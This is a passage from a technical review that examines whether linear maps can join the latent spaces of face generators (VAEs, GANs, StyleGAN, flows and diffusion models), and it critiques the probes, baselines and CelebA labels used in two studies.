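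In the other direction, the VAE decoder gets closer to the photograph than the GAN that supplied the code, with an error of 0.0254 compared with 0.0284. Asperti and Tonelli point out the same effect in some of their example faces. This is probably because the VAE's smoother pictures have fewer sharp details in the wrong place, since the linear map can't have added information about the photograph.

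In the table, the maps from the basic VAE to another VAE and to the Split-VAE have nearly the same picture error, but their latent errors are 0.03 and 0.72. Part of the reason is that a linear map from 64 numbers can reach only 64 of the Split-VAE's 150 dimensions. If all 150 coordinates have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, even the best linear map would leave 86 dimensions unexplained, so its latent error would be at least 86/150, or 0.57. The similar picture errors show that most of the missing information has little effect on the decoded picture.

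This limit cannot explain the gap between VAE-to-VAE and GAN-to-GAN maps, because both connect two 64-dimensional spaces. The latent error is 0.03 for the VAEs and 0.43 for the GANs, although the two models in each pair differ only in their training run. Either GAN training is less repeatable, or the codes that the inversion networks assign to photographs are unreliable.

The GAN-to-GAN map's picture error is 0.0232 higher than the VAE-to-VAE map's. About nine tenths of that gap (0.0211) is already present in the models' own reconstructions, because the GAN and its inversion network reproduce photographs less accurately than the VAE. These figures don't show whether the inversion network fails to find the right code or the GAN has no code for the face.

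It is harder to tell how much of the latent gap comes from inversion error, but moderate inversion noise would be enough to produce it. Suppose two GANs have perfectly matching latent spaces, and each inversion network adds independent errors that make up a quarter of the variance of its codes. The best linear map could then explain only 0.75², or 56%, of the variance in the target codes. If those codes have variance 1, the latent error would be 0.44, almost exactly what Asperti and Tonelli found.

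They do not report how accurate the basic GAN's inversion network is, so this is only a possibility. Real differences between the two GANs might also contribute. GANs often fail to cover some kinds of training picture (mode collapse), and two runs might leave out different kinds. Testing on generated pictures would not fully settle the matter, because their codes are known only for the GAN that made them, and the other GAN would still need inversion.

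Asperti and Tonelli conclude that the organisation of a latent space depends little on the training run, the architecture or the objective, and that GANs and VAEs share the same space. Their evidence is good for different runs and architectures of VAEs, but weaker for different objectives, because every comparison between a VAE and the basic GAN also includes the errors of the inversion network.

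### StyleGAN and the faces it could not make

The StyleGAN experiment avoided this problem because it used generated faces whose codes in the W space are known. Asperti and Tonelli cropped these faces, shrank them to 64 by 64 pixels and encoded them with the Split-VAE to get the second code in each pair.

The map from StyleGAN's W space to the Split-VAE had about half the latent error of the map from the basic GAN (0.45 compared with 0.86). StyleGAN's codes are better sources because they need no inversion and have 512 numbers instead of 64. The improvement suggests that inversion and the smaller code, rather than adversarial training itself, held back the basic GAN.

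However, the test pictures were probably also easier. StyleGAN's faces are more conventional than the photographs in CelebA, so the average face would be a better guess for them. The map's picture error, measured against the Split-VAE's own reconstruction, is 0.014. That is 76% below the CelebA baseline, but the reduction would probably be smaller against a baseline computed on generated faces.

The reverse map, from the Split-VAE to W, has a picture error of 0.076, which is above the average-face baseline of 0.058. That is hard to reconcile with Asperti and Tonelli's description of its pictures as very good.

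A difference in pixel scale might explain this. The basic VAE and GAN produce pixel values between 0 and 1, whereas implementations of StyleGAN commonly use values between −1 and 1, which makes every squared error four times larger. On the 0-to-1 scale, 0.076 would be 0.019. If StyleGAN's reconstruction error of 0.251 were on the same scale as the error of 0.183 between two different faces from the support set, StyleGAN's copy of a face would be further from the original than a random other face, which also suggests that the scales differ. Differences in cropping may also contribute. Until the scale is known, it is safest to compare errors on StyleGAN's pictures only with one another.

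The difference between 0.251 on the support set and 0.026 on StyleGAN's own faces is large whatever scale is used. Asperti and Tonelli infer that StyleGAN's latent space corresponds to only part of the latent spaces of models trained on the whole of CelebA. They suspect that its training data, CelebA-HQ, is the cause, and criticise StyleGAN for generating standard faces at the expense of ones with oddities and defects. They also warn against using generated pictures as extra training data, because these would leave out the same unusual cases.

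Their failed search for better codes supports this reading, but a search can miss a code that exists. *DeltaSpace* (2023), a paper on editing pictures with text instructions, reports that details often change when people edit photographs with StyleGAN, because they cannot find codes that reproduce the photographs accurately. The linear maps for StyleGAN therefore show a match only for faces that StyleGAN generates.

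### Which encoders stitched well in 2024

Badrinath and colleagues joined a VAE, a VQ-VAE, a flow, a diffusion model and a GAN in pairs. The GAN follows StyleGAN2-ADA, a later version of StyleGAN. When they describe the results, they rank the encoders but don't quote individual scores.

The flow and VQ-VAE encoders did best. Given codes from either one, every decoder produced pictures that resembled those it produces from its own codes, and all four scores (latent error, pixel error, LPIPS and FID) were relatively low. The size of the latent code didn't determine the outcome, since the VQ-VAE's codes have 768 numbers and the flow's have 12,288.

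The decoder determines how demanding this test is. If a decoder reproduces only the pose, hair colour and background, the map has to carry only those features. A decoder that also shows the shape of the eyes and mouth requires a more accurate code. A good match with a blurry decoder is therefore weaker evidence than an equally good match with a sharp one.

The VAE and diffusion encoders barely outperformed the random encoder, which is a very low bar. A map from 512 random numbers should do slightly worse than always predicting the average target code, with a latent error about 6% higher on new pictures, because it fits chance patterns in the 9,000 training pictures. An encoder that barely beats this conveys little more than the fact that the picture shows a face.

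Badrinath and colleagues attribute the VAE's poor results to information lost in encoding, noting that its reconstructions are poor even with its own decoder. They attribute the diffusion model's poor results to its code, which is a heavily noised copy of the photograph rather than a learned encoding. The maps could pick up what remained of the photograph, which was sometimes enough to produce a picture roughly like the target.

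The diffusion model had a different weakness as a decoder. It often kept the geometry of the face but not the colours when given codes mapped from other models. It also exaggerated some features. In one example, the face had a distinct, block-like fringe when the codes came from the flow and VQ-VAE encoders.

Badrinath and colleagues did not expect stitching to the diffusion decoder to work at all. Each number in a diffusion code corresponds to a particular place in the picture, so the code stores a fringe as values at the pixels where it appears. A map into this space has to turn a general description of a face into values at thousands of separate positions. The researchers think this spatial arrangement explains why stitching preserves geometry better than colours.

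### Why the GAN always produces a face

When Badrinath and colleagues stitched each encoder to the GAN decoder, all of them produced a recognisable face, even the two that otherwise performed poorly. This is because the discriminator can reject the picture from any sampled code, so the generator learns to make a plausible face from almost every code it is likely to receive.

Linear regression makes implausible codes even less likely. When the source model's latent code is uninformative, the regression predicts something close to the average target code, which should produce an ordinary face. The stitched model can therefore return a convincing picture even when the map has learned almost nothing about the person in the original.

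Missing information is easier to notice in a VAE's picture, where it causes blur, than in a GAN's, where realistic but invented detail takes its place.

The test of a stitched model is therefore whether its face resembles the particular original. Badrinath and colleagues report that landing near the correct code was enough to preserve most characteristics, including age, hair and skin colour and expression, and that the flow and VQ-VAE encoders came closest. One could measure the resemblance by using a neutral network to match each stitched face to its original among the 100 test pictures, where guessing would be right 1% of the time. Neither study reports such a test.

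### Why did the VAE succeed in 2022 and fail in 2024?

The two studies' results for VAEs differ sharply. Asperti and Tonelli's basic VAE had 64 numbers per code, and a map from it to another VAE explained about 82% of pixel variance, while a map to the GAN explained at least 42%. Badrinath and colleagues' VAE had eight times as many numbers per code but did little better than random codes. Information loss is a plausible explanation for that VAE's poor result, but it cannot be a general property of VAEs.

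The models themselves may account for much of the difference. Asperti and Tonelli trained their VAEs for the study and balanced the two parts of the training loss to reduce blur. Badrinath and colleagues took theirs from DiffuseVAE, which combines a VAE with a diffusion model. The diffusion model can add details later, so the VAE may not need to keep them. The pretrained models were also trained on slightly different crops of the photographs, and an encoder may produce worse codes for faces framed differently from those in its training pictures.

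The 2024 study also used harder targets. It mapped VAE codes into a quantised space, a GAN's style space and two spaces of 12,288 dimensions. The earlier study mapped VAE codes mostly into other small latent spaces, and its basic VAE and GAN shared much of their architecture.

The scores differ too. Pixel error, the only picture score in the earlier study, is lenient towards blur, while LPIPS and FID penalise it.

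Badrinath and colleagues did not test these explanations against each other. Comparing each stitched result's error with the VAE's own reconstruction error, as the earlier study did, would help. If the stitched picture is about as poor as the VAE's own reconstruction, the code probably lacks the information; if it is much worse, the code has the information but the linear map cannot extract it. The VAE's codes do contain some information, because linear probes could predict some attributes from them well.

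The disagreement affects how to read the main claim in the 2024 study's abstract, that linear maps between latent spaces of "performant" models preserve most visual information. If "performant" means good at generating pictures, the diffusion model is an obvious problem for that claim, because it belongs to the family behind today's best generators but was one of the two weakest encoders.

If the word instead refers to encoders that retain the picture, the claim fits the results better, but it is then partly true by definition, because no decoder can restore details missing from the source latent code. Badrinath and colleagues do not define the word independently of how well the models stitch. In their discussion, they limit the broader hypothesis to "meaningful" latent representations, which seems to exclude the diffusion codes.

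The flow encoder's success is still informative, because a code can retain the whole picture in a form that no linear map can use, as the example with smiles and hats showed. The flow's codes contain everything, and a linear map could extract enough for several different decoders to use. But its 12,288 inputs make the map very flexible, and without a comparison with a map fitted directly to the pixels, it is unclear how much the flow's training contributes.

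### Other datasets and newer models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of these linear maps between different kinds of generator on pictures other than faces or on current text-to-image models. Asperti and Tonelli hoped to confirm their results on other datasets. Badrinath and colleagues expected similar results from latent diffusion, in which a diffusion model works on an autoencoder's codes, because the autoencoder is the part that learns the representation.

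Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test on other pictures in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*. They trained pairs of plain autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the training pictures. They then used 1,000 pictures to fit maps between the 500-dimensional latent spaces. The table shows the mean squared error between the original and stitched pictures on four datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100).

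| Map between the two autoencoders | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Rotation or reflection | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Linear | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Linear with added constant | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

These results show that two trainings of one model also match on pictures far more varied than aligned faces. They do not show how much the maps lose, because the table has no errors for the intact autoencoders and no average-picture baseline. Giving a decoder unconverted codes from another network is a very weak baseline.

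A rotation rebuilds the pictures nearly as well as a general linear map, though the difference is somewhat larger in the latent codes. On MNIST, the average cosine similarity between mapped and target codes was 0.90 for the best rotation and 0.94 for the linear map with a constant, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

Maiorca and colleagues conclude that rotations are too narrow a class to describe how such autoencoders are related. But part of the gap may come from how they fitted the maps. They trained the map with a constant term by gradient descent and calculated the map without one directly. The constant term had little left to correct, because they had already centred the codes.

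Replacing the fitted linear map with its nearest rotation lowered the cosine similarity on MNIST to 0.79, but the picture error stayed at 0.02. As with the maps into the Split-VAE, a decoder can produce nearly the same picture from a code with substantial errors if those errors fall in directions that hardly affect the picture.

Researchers connecting different kinds of network for practical purposes have often used maps that are more flexible than linear ones. *Diffusion-driven GAN Inversion for Multi-Modal Face Image Generation* (2024) uses a trained convolutional network to convert features from the middle of a diffusion model into codes for a face GAN. This avoids the noisy codes that Badrinath and colleagues used, but it does not test whether a linear map would be enough. The stitching experiment in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) joins pretrained image encoders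 to classifiers, so its results concern labels rather than rebuilt pictures.

*InstantFusion* (Dai, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiments with recent generators. The researchers stopped the text-to-image model SD3 partway through removing noise and passed the unfinished latent code to another model without converting it. SD3.5, from the same family, finished the picture seamlessly. FLUX.1, from a different family, introduced local artefacts but kept the pictured cup in the centre and preserved the rough layout.

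Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that the models share some coarse structure. But the layout might survive simply because both models' codes are grids of 128 by 128 positions, each corresponding to a region of the picture. An object could stay in place even if the two models used the 16 numbers at each position differently.

For reliable transfers, they trained a small nonlinear network for each generator. The method requires the generators to share an autoencoder. When Qwen-Image started the picture and FLUX.1 finished it, replacing the main blocks of these networks with ordinary convolutional layers lowered the score on GenEval-v2, a test of how well pictures match their prompts, from 36.54 to 17.37. FLUX.1 alone scored 22.86.

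This suggests that simple conversions between current models can lose a lot, but the convolutional layers are not the same as a linear map fitted by regression. Also, the score measures whether the finished picture matches the prompt, not whether it is the picture Qwen-Image would have produced.

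## Which attributes survive the mapping, and how early are they learned?

Badrinath and colleagues applied their linear probes to both the mapped codes and the target model's own codes. The two sets of predictions agreed best for Male, Heavy Makeup and other attributes linked to gender. However, the probes for these attributes had unusually large training sets, and the Male labels are the most consistent in CelebA, so the ranking may partly reflect how the probes were built.

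### What the probes found

To balance the training set for each attribute, the researchers counted how many of the first 9,000 CelebA pictures had the attribute and how many did not, then took 80% of the smaller number from each group. If 3,000 faces had the attribute, they trained the probe on 2,400 faces with it and 2,400 without.

Probes for Male and Heavy Makeup were about 80% accurate on the VAE, VQ-VAE and flow spaces. Across attributes, the flow and VQ-VAE spaces were the easiest to divide with a flat boundary, and the diffusion space was hard to divide this way. Probes on the flow mostly made the same predictions from codes mapped from the VQ-VAE as from the flow's own codes, and probes on the VQ-VAE were similarly consistent with codes mapped from the flow. Codes mapped from the GAN also gave fairly high agreement. Badrinath and colleagues conclude that two models stitch well when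 both represent attributes linearly.

They suggest that an attribute is represented similarly across models either because it is evenly split in the training data, like Smiling, or because it explains much of the variance in the pictures, like Male. These two explanations are closely related. Suppose a share p of faces has an attribute, and the average codes of faces with and without it are m₁ and m₀. If V is the total variance of the codes, the attribute accounts for a share

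p(1 − p)‖m₁ − m₀‖² / V.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an attribute that half of all faces have, but only about 0.02 for one that 2% have. The squared distance is large if the attribute changes much of the code. Maps fitted by ridge regression favour attributes with a large share, because the penalty shrinks low-variance directions most. Badrinath and colleagues did not report this share for any attribute, so their explanations remain hypotheses.

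Gender-related attributes agreed well even when the source codes were the diffusion model's noised photographs, perhaps because gender shows in many pixels at once. If an attribute shifts n pixel values by δ each, and each value has independent noise with standard deviation σ, a probe that sums those values separates the two groups by √n·δ/σ standard deviations. For the same shift per value, an attribute visible in 1,000 values therefore produces ten times the separation of one visible in ten.

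Surprisingly, a probe was often more accurate on codes mapped from a space where attributes were easier to separate than on codes from its own space. Badrinath and colleagues use this to explain why some stitched pictures exaggerated features such as a fringe. Regression can produce this gain by removing noise. No other model's code can predict the random noise in a diffusion code, so a least-squares map reproduces mainly the part that depends on the photograph. The probe then receives cleaner codes than those it was trained on. If normally distributed noise limits a probe to 80% accuracy, halving the variance of that noise raises its accuracy to about 88%, even though the map adds no information about the face.

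### How reliable is the ranking?

An accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, and the difference between two attributes tested on separate faces has a standard error of about 4 points, so a gap of less than about 8 points could easily be chance. The best of many scores is also likely to be inflated by chance. If all 40 probes had a true accuracy of 70%, the best would typically score about 77%. The 80% result for gender in three different spaces is probably not due to chance, but the order of attributes with similar scores means little.

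Agreement partly measures how accurate the probe is. Suppose a probe is right on 80% of faces with either kind of code, and its errors on the two are independent. It is right both times on 64% of faces and wrong both times on 4%, so its predictions agree on 68%. At 60% accuracy, they would agree on 52%. An attribute that is easier to predict therefore tends to rank higher on agreement even if the map preserves it no better. Errors on the same face are unlikely to be independent, which would raise both agreement figures.

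Giving the same answer most of the time also inflates agreement. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) give the example of two sets of random labels, each with 90% of one kind and 10% of the other, which match on 82% of pictures. Raw agreement percentages are therefore hard to compare between attributes without a chance baseline for each.

Whether an attribute survives also depends on how many faces lie near the probe's boundary. A probe calculates a score and predicts "yes" if it is above zero, so a mapping error changes the prediction only if it pushes the score across zero. For example, two attributes might both have scores with variance 1, and a map might add an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.5 to each score. If the first attribute's scores are all either −1 or 1, about 98% of predictions stay the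 same. If the second attribute's scores are normally distributed around zero, only about 85% do, although the map has preserved both scores equally well.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, found a related effect with an image classifier. They compared how often it detected each attribute in CelebA photographs and in faces from generators trained on CelebA. For attributes that vary by degree, many faces lay near the classifier's boundary, and the smallest average difference in frequency was 3.25 percentage points. It fell to 0.71 points for attributes closer to a plain yes or no. The Male attribute may benefit from a similarly clear division, though its probe was only 80% accurate and so cannot have separated the two groups cleanly.

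The size of the training sets is a more serious problem. An attribute present in 2% of pictures appears in about 180 of the first 9,000. Training the probe uses 144 of these positive examples, which leaves 36 for a test that requires 100. Any attribute rarer than about 5.6% has too few test examples, and Badrinath and colleagues do not explain how they obtained the missing ones.

The table shows estimated training sets for six attributes, based on label frequencies in 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces that Wu and colleagues found in CelebA. The last column gives their measure of how often the labels within a pair conflict, from 0 for perfect consistency to 1 for labels no better than random.

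| Attribute | Share of pictures | Estimated training faces in each group | Label inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 50% | 3,600 | 0.077 |
| Male | 44% | 3,200 | 0.005 |
| Heavy Makeup | 40% | 2,800 | 0.103 |
| Pointy Nose | 28% | 2,000 | 0.425 |
| Bald | 3% | 220 | 0.084 |
| Wearing Hat | 3% | 200 | 0.045 |

The hat probe learns a boundary in the flow's 12,288-dimensional latent space from about 400 faces, while the Male probe learns from about 6,400. The hat probe would therefore probably be less accurate even if the flow represented both attributes equally well, so the apparent advantage of evenly split attributes may come from the probes rather than the generators. Training every probe on the same number of faces, such as 144 with the attribute and 144 without, would help separate these possibilities.

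Wrong labels also limit how accurate a probe can appear. Wu and colleagues had two people check samples of the labels and found errors in 43.4% of "bald" labels but only 0.41% of "not bald" ones. A probe that recognised baldness perfectly would score about 78% on a balanced test with these labels. For Male, with error rates of 4.2% and 0.18%, a perfect probe would score about 98%.

### One gender signal behind several attributes

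The Male and Heavy Makeup labels are far from independent in CelebA. Park and He calculated correlations between labels across the whole dataset in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026). They treat Male as a record of how a face looked to the labeller, not of the person's identity.

| Pair of labels | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Male and Heavy Makeup | −0.667 |
| Male and Wearing Lipstick | −0.789 |
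| Heavy Makeup and Wearing Lipstick | 0.802 |
| Smiling and High Cheekbones | 0.683 |

*Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) reports that the share of women among faces labelled Heavy Makeup is 1.0 after rounding. A probe could therefore do well on makeup by detecting only apparent sex. In the sample of duplicates, 4,488 of the 10,136 faces are labelled Male, and 6,128 are not labelled Heavy Makeup. If no men wear heavy makeup, men account for 73% of the faces without it. A probe that predicted makeup for every woman and no man would be right on all the faces with makeup and 73% of those without. It would score about 87% on a balanced test, which is higher than the probes of Badrinath and colleagues scored.

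Their results for Male and Heavy Makeup are therefore closer to one finding than two. A map that preserved a single gender direction could produce high agreement on both attributes and on lipstick. Testing the makeup probe only on women would show whether the map also preserves makeup itself, but the researchers do not report this test.

Networks do pick up these associations. *Attention IoU* (Serianni, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares the image regions that a CelebA classifier relies on for different attributes. Blond hair and wavy hair correlate similarly with Male in the labels, but the classifier's regions for Male were closer to those for blond hair than to those for wavy hair.

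Similar overlaps exist within a single generator. *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (2016) derived a latent direction for each of 13 CelebA attributes. The direction for Attractive correlated positively with makeup and negatively with Male, while Smiling correlated little with most of the others. Good agreement on Smiling is therefore better evidence of a second shared feature than good agreement on Heavy Makeup.

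### What a successful probe shows

An accurate probe shows that a linear boundary can extract an attribute from the codes, but not that training created this arrangement or that the decoder uses it. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a consensus that probe accuracy is meaningful only relative to a stated control. A failed probe is weak evidence that the information is missing, since the code may hold it in a nonlinear form.

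A common control is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. This control adds little for face generators, because no probe can predict independently assigned random labels for new pictures, so the control accuracy on a balanced test would be about 50%. Training probes on an untrained generator's codes and on the raw pixels would be more useful, but Badrinath and colleagues report neither control.

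These controls matter because a linear probe can read attributes from an untrained network. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) proves that, under certain smoothness conditions, a linear probe can recover a property of the input from enough random features. The paper also tests image-recognition networks with trained and random weights. Linear probes explained 39% to 41% of the variance in the 40 CelebA labels with trained weights, but only 7% to 12% with random weights. On 3D Shapes, a dataset of simple rendered objects, probes on one of the networks explained 96% of the variance with either set of weights, and probes on raw pixels explained nearly 100%.

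The same researchers tested cartoon faces with known settings. An untrained network could recover the position, size and skin colour of the face, but recovering the shape of the eyes and mouth required training. This suggests that coarse features need the strictest controls. In CelebA, even a smile may be easy to detect from pixels, because the images are aligned so that the mouth is in nearly the same place in each one. A pixel control is most important for the flow, because its codes retain all the information in the picture.

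Kutluozen and colleagues also ran the regression in reverse and found that the 40 labels explain 17% to 25% of the variance in a trained network's features, compared with 7% to 11% for an untrained network. Running this reverse regression on one label at a time in a generator's latent space would directly test whether the attributes that survive the mapping best are those that explain the most variance.

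Whether a network uses an attribute is harder to establish. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks trained to count objects. A probe could read the count from parts of the final layers that apparently no longer passed it on to the output. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that probes fitted by ordinary least squares can predict a variable accurately along directions that a language model does not use. Lasso adds a penalty to the least-squares fit, but that alone does not show that the decoder uses the direction.

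For a generator, a more direct test is to move a code along the probe's direction and see whether the decoded face changes as expected. *The Universal Normal Embedding* (Tasker, Betser and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model. Moving codes along probe directions changed smiles, apparent gender and apparent age. A direction for adding a goatee also changed the structure of the face, until its overlap with the unwanted direction was removed.

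Tasker and colleagues also provide newer evidence that attributes can survive a linear map. They used DDIM inversion, which runs a diffusion model's deterministic sampler backwards, to find noise codes for CelebA photographs in three models of the Stable Diffusion family. They used ridge regression to fit linear maps from these codes, each with about 16,000 numbers, to the spaces of three image-recognition networks. Classifiers trained in those spaces lost less than 0.3 percentage points of accuracy on the mapped codes. The average cosine similarity between mapped and target codes was only 0.54 to 0.81, so the attributes survived better than the codes as a whole.

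The small loss is less impressive if the 4,000 test faces had the usual mix of attributes. In the duplicate faces that Wu and colleagues studied, always guessing the more common answer would be right 79% of the time, averaged over the 40 attributes. For a rare attribute, a classifier could miss nearly every face that has it and still score above 95%. Accuracy on balanced classes would be a stricter test.

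### Attributes during the training of a flow

Badrinath and colleagues also examined when attributes become readable. They trained a Glow flow on CelebA for 26 epochs (full passes through the training pictures). At checkpoints five epochs apart, they froze the model and trained probes for 10 attributes on its codes.

Probe accuracy began to level off for all 10 attributes by epoch 6. For Smiling and the attributes linked to gender, it changed little after epoch 1. The researchers also encoded a picture with each partly trained flow and decoded it with the fully trained one. The decoded images improved with training, but only slightly after epoch 11. The researchers suggest that a "universal" representation is natural for models to learn, and that later training mainly improves the decoder.

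The timing is imprecise because there is no checkpoint between epochs 1 and 6. Accuracy could have levelled off anywhere from 4% to 23% of the way through training. Even epoch 1 isn't especially early, because by then the flow has already been trained on every picture once.

Probe accuracy before training is an important missing measurement. In the standard Glow design, the nonlinear parts initially have no effect, so an untrained flow only rescales, shifts and linearly mixes pixel values. A linear probe on its codes can therefore use much the same information as a probe on raw pixels. If gender and smiling were already easy to predict before training, stable accuracy after epoch 1 would show only that training did not make them harder to predict. If accuracy jumped during the first epoch, there would be much stronger evidence that the flow learns these attributes early.

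The representation could also change while probe accuracy stays stable. The researchers trained new probes at each checkpoint, so the direction for smiling could have rotated completely and still been equally easy to find. Applying the epoch-1 probe to later codes would detect this. The reconstruction test is better evidence of stability because it runs codes from an earlier version of the model through the final decoder.

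The suggestion that later training improves the decoder while the latent representation stays roughly fixed is hard to apply to a flow. A flow's decoder is its encoder run backwards, so training cannot change one without changing the other. The codes of real photographs might still change little while pictures generated from random codes improve, but this experiment did not measure that.

Even a perfectly stable representation in this flow would not show that different models converge early, because all the checkpoints come from one training run and each starts from the previous one's arrangement of codes. A second flow with different starting weights might settle just as quickly into another arrangement, and a VAE or a GAN might settle much later. Testing early convergence would require training several models independently, fitting linear maps between them at each checkpoint, and measuring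 how soon the error on new pictures stops falling.

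## Is the noise in a diffusion model a latent representation?

Whether the noise is a latent representation depends on how it was made. Adding random noise to a photograph produces a damaged copy without using the trained network. Running a deterministic sampler backwards from the photograph produces noise from which the same network can rebuild the photograph almost exactly. Researchers also use a third kind of code, the activations, which are the internal values the network computes while it removes noise.

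| Candidate code | Do the trained weights affect it? | Codes per photograph | Can the model rebuild the photograph from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph with random noise added | No | A new one for every draw of noise | Less and less as the noise increases |
| Noise recovered by DDIM inversion | Yes | One | Almost exactly |
| Activations inside the denoiser | Yes | One set for each denoising step | Not from the activations alone |

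### Added noise and recovered noise

During training, a diffusion model sees mixtures of a photograph x and Gaussian noise ε:

√ᾱ·x + √(1 − ᾱ)·ε,

where ᾱ falls from 1 for a clean picture to nearly 0 for pure noise. The formula contains no trained weights, so a trained diffusion model and an untrained one would give a photograph the same code. Every new draw of ε also gives the same photograph a different code. A linear map from such codes to a VAE's codes therefore tests how much of a photograph regression can recover from under the noise, and not what the diffusion model has learned.

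DDIM inversion avoids both problems. DDIM is a sampler that can run without adding fresh noise, so the starting noise alone determines the picture. To invert it, a researcher starts from a photograph, uses the network to predict the noise in it, and takes a small step towards a noisier picture. Repeating this many times gives a code as large as the picture. If the steps were exact, every photograph would have exactly one code, as in a normalizing flow. In practice, small errors build up because each step uses the network's prediction for the current picture in place of the prediction for the noisier one, which is not yet available.

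These errors leave patterns in the recovered noise. *There and Back Again* (2024) compared recovered noise with true Gaussian noise in several diffusion models, mostly using 100 steps. Neighbouring pixels in the recovered noise were significantly correlated, and in small models that work directly on pixels, patterns from the photograph were visible. A linear map fitted to recovered noise might therefore rely on these patterns as well as on the way the model arranges its usual starting noise.

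### Activations inside the denoiser

The denoiser in many diffusion models is a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input to a coarse grid and then expands it again. In *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) looked for a representation that would make pictures easier to edit, and proposed the activations at the U-Net's narrowest point, the bottleneck. They called this latent space h-space. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) defines h-space as the bottleneck activations across all denoising steps, so each picture has a series of them.

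Their editing method begins with DDIM inversion, as *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) explains. It then generates an image from the recovered noise. Each DDIM step combines the network's current estimate of the clean picture with a term that puts back the right amount of noise. During some steps, the method adds a fixed change Δh to the bottleneck activations when computing the estimate, but not when computing the noise term. This pushes the result towards an attribute such as a smile.

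Kwon and colleagues report that h-space is homogeneous (the same Δh has a similar effect on different pictures), linear, robust and consistent across steps. These properties make a latent space promising for linear maps. But h-space does not replace the noise code, because the edit still has to start from the recovered noise. The U-Net also has connections that carry fine detail around the bottleneck, so even a map that predicted the bottleneck activations perfectly would not be enough to rebuild the photograph.

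Many newer diffusion models use a transformer, which keeps the same resolution throughout and has no bottleneck. In *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong* (2026), Meng, Huang and colleagues looked for the layers that carry meaning in such models. They used each layer's activations to match corresponding points in different photographs, such as the left ears of two cats. Accuracy rose with depth up to an intermediate layer, then fell. *Diff-Feat* (2025) found that intermediate layers also worked best for image classification, in models of several depths.

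The usual explanation is that features go from coarse to fine, and that the intermediate ones suit the task best. Meng and colleagues argue instead that the abstract description is a by-product of training the network to predict the noise, the clean picture or a mixture of the two. In their account, the later layers add the signal for this prediction, which masks the description. Their linear regressions support this. They recovered the clean picture increasingly well through the layers, but recovered the features of DINOv2, a separate image-recognition network, best near the peak.

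They also found that networks trained to predict a mixture of the noise and the picture start building the abstract description later than networks trained to predict only one of the two. Layers with the same number in two diffusion transformers may therefore be at different stages of the computation, so a poor linear fit between those layers could be due to the choice of layer.

### Which code did Badrinath and colleagues use?

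Badrinath and colleagues probably obtained their diffusion codes by DDIM inversion. They describe running "the forward process using the DDIM scheduler with 50 timesteps". "Forward process" usually means adding random noise, but random noising can reach any noise level in one step, so it wouldn't need 50. DDIM inversion does work step by step, and the paper on h-space directions calls it a "deterministic DDIM forward process".

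The rest of their wording points to random noise. They describe the codes as heavily noised photographs, suggest that gender is the signal most likely to survive the noising, and say that progressive noising, unlike the encoding in other models, does not force the model to learn a representation.

If gender survived, the random noise cannot have been added all the way to the end of a standard schedule. A common schedule has 1,000 noise levels and ends with ᾱ at about 0.00004. On the scale of the photographs, the noise then has a variance of about 25,000 in every direction, or a standard deviation of 158. The average-face error of 0.058 per pixel value becomes 0.232 on the −1 to 1 scale that diffusion models usually use, so the total variance of the photographs across all 12,288 pixel values is about 2,850. If apparent gender accounted for 5% of that variance and split the faces evenly, the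 average male and female faces would be about 24 units apart. Even an ideal linear probe would then identify apparent gender correctly only about 53% of the time.

Gender agreed closely after mapping from diffusion codes, which suggests that more of the photograph remained in the codes. Stopping after the first 50 of the 1,000 noise levels would not fit the description either, because ᾱ would still be about 0.97 and the face would be clearly visible. The codes were most likely made by adding random noise up to some level in between, or by inversion.

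If the researchers added random noise, the diffusion encoder's results were weak because the noise damaged the photographs, and an untrained diffusion model would have given the same codes. The diffusion space would also be a strange target for other models' codes, because no map can predict random noise. A mapped code would therefore be much smaller in magnitude than the noise the sampler normally starts from, which may have contributed to the wrong colours in the stitched pictures.

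The study more likely used random noise than inversion, because Tasker and colleagues did use DDIM inversion, and their linear maps from Stable Diffusion's noise codes preserved facial attributes well. If the study used random noise, it never tested how a diffusion model encodes a face. If it used inversion, the codes would contain nearly all of the photograph, and the weak results would suggest that diffusion models arrange this information in a way that a linear map cannot use.

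### The same noise gives the same picture

Other studies start two diffusion models from the same noise and compare the pictures they generate. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, call agreement between these pictures reproducibility. They measured the similarity of each pair, up to a maximum of 1, with SSCD, a network built to detect copied images. Their reproducibility score is the share of 10,000 starting noises for which the two models' pictures have a similarity above 0.6.

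They compared seven diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10. The models included U-Nets and a transformer, and differed in how they added noise, how they were trained and which deterministic sampler they used. The two least similar models had a reproducibility score of 0.7. A second score, the share of image pairs whose pixel values differ by less than 15 on average (on a scale of 0 to 255), was at least 0.68.

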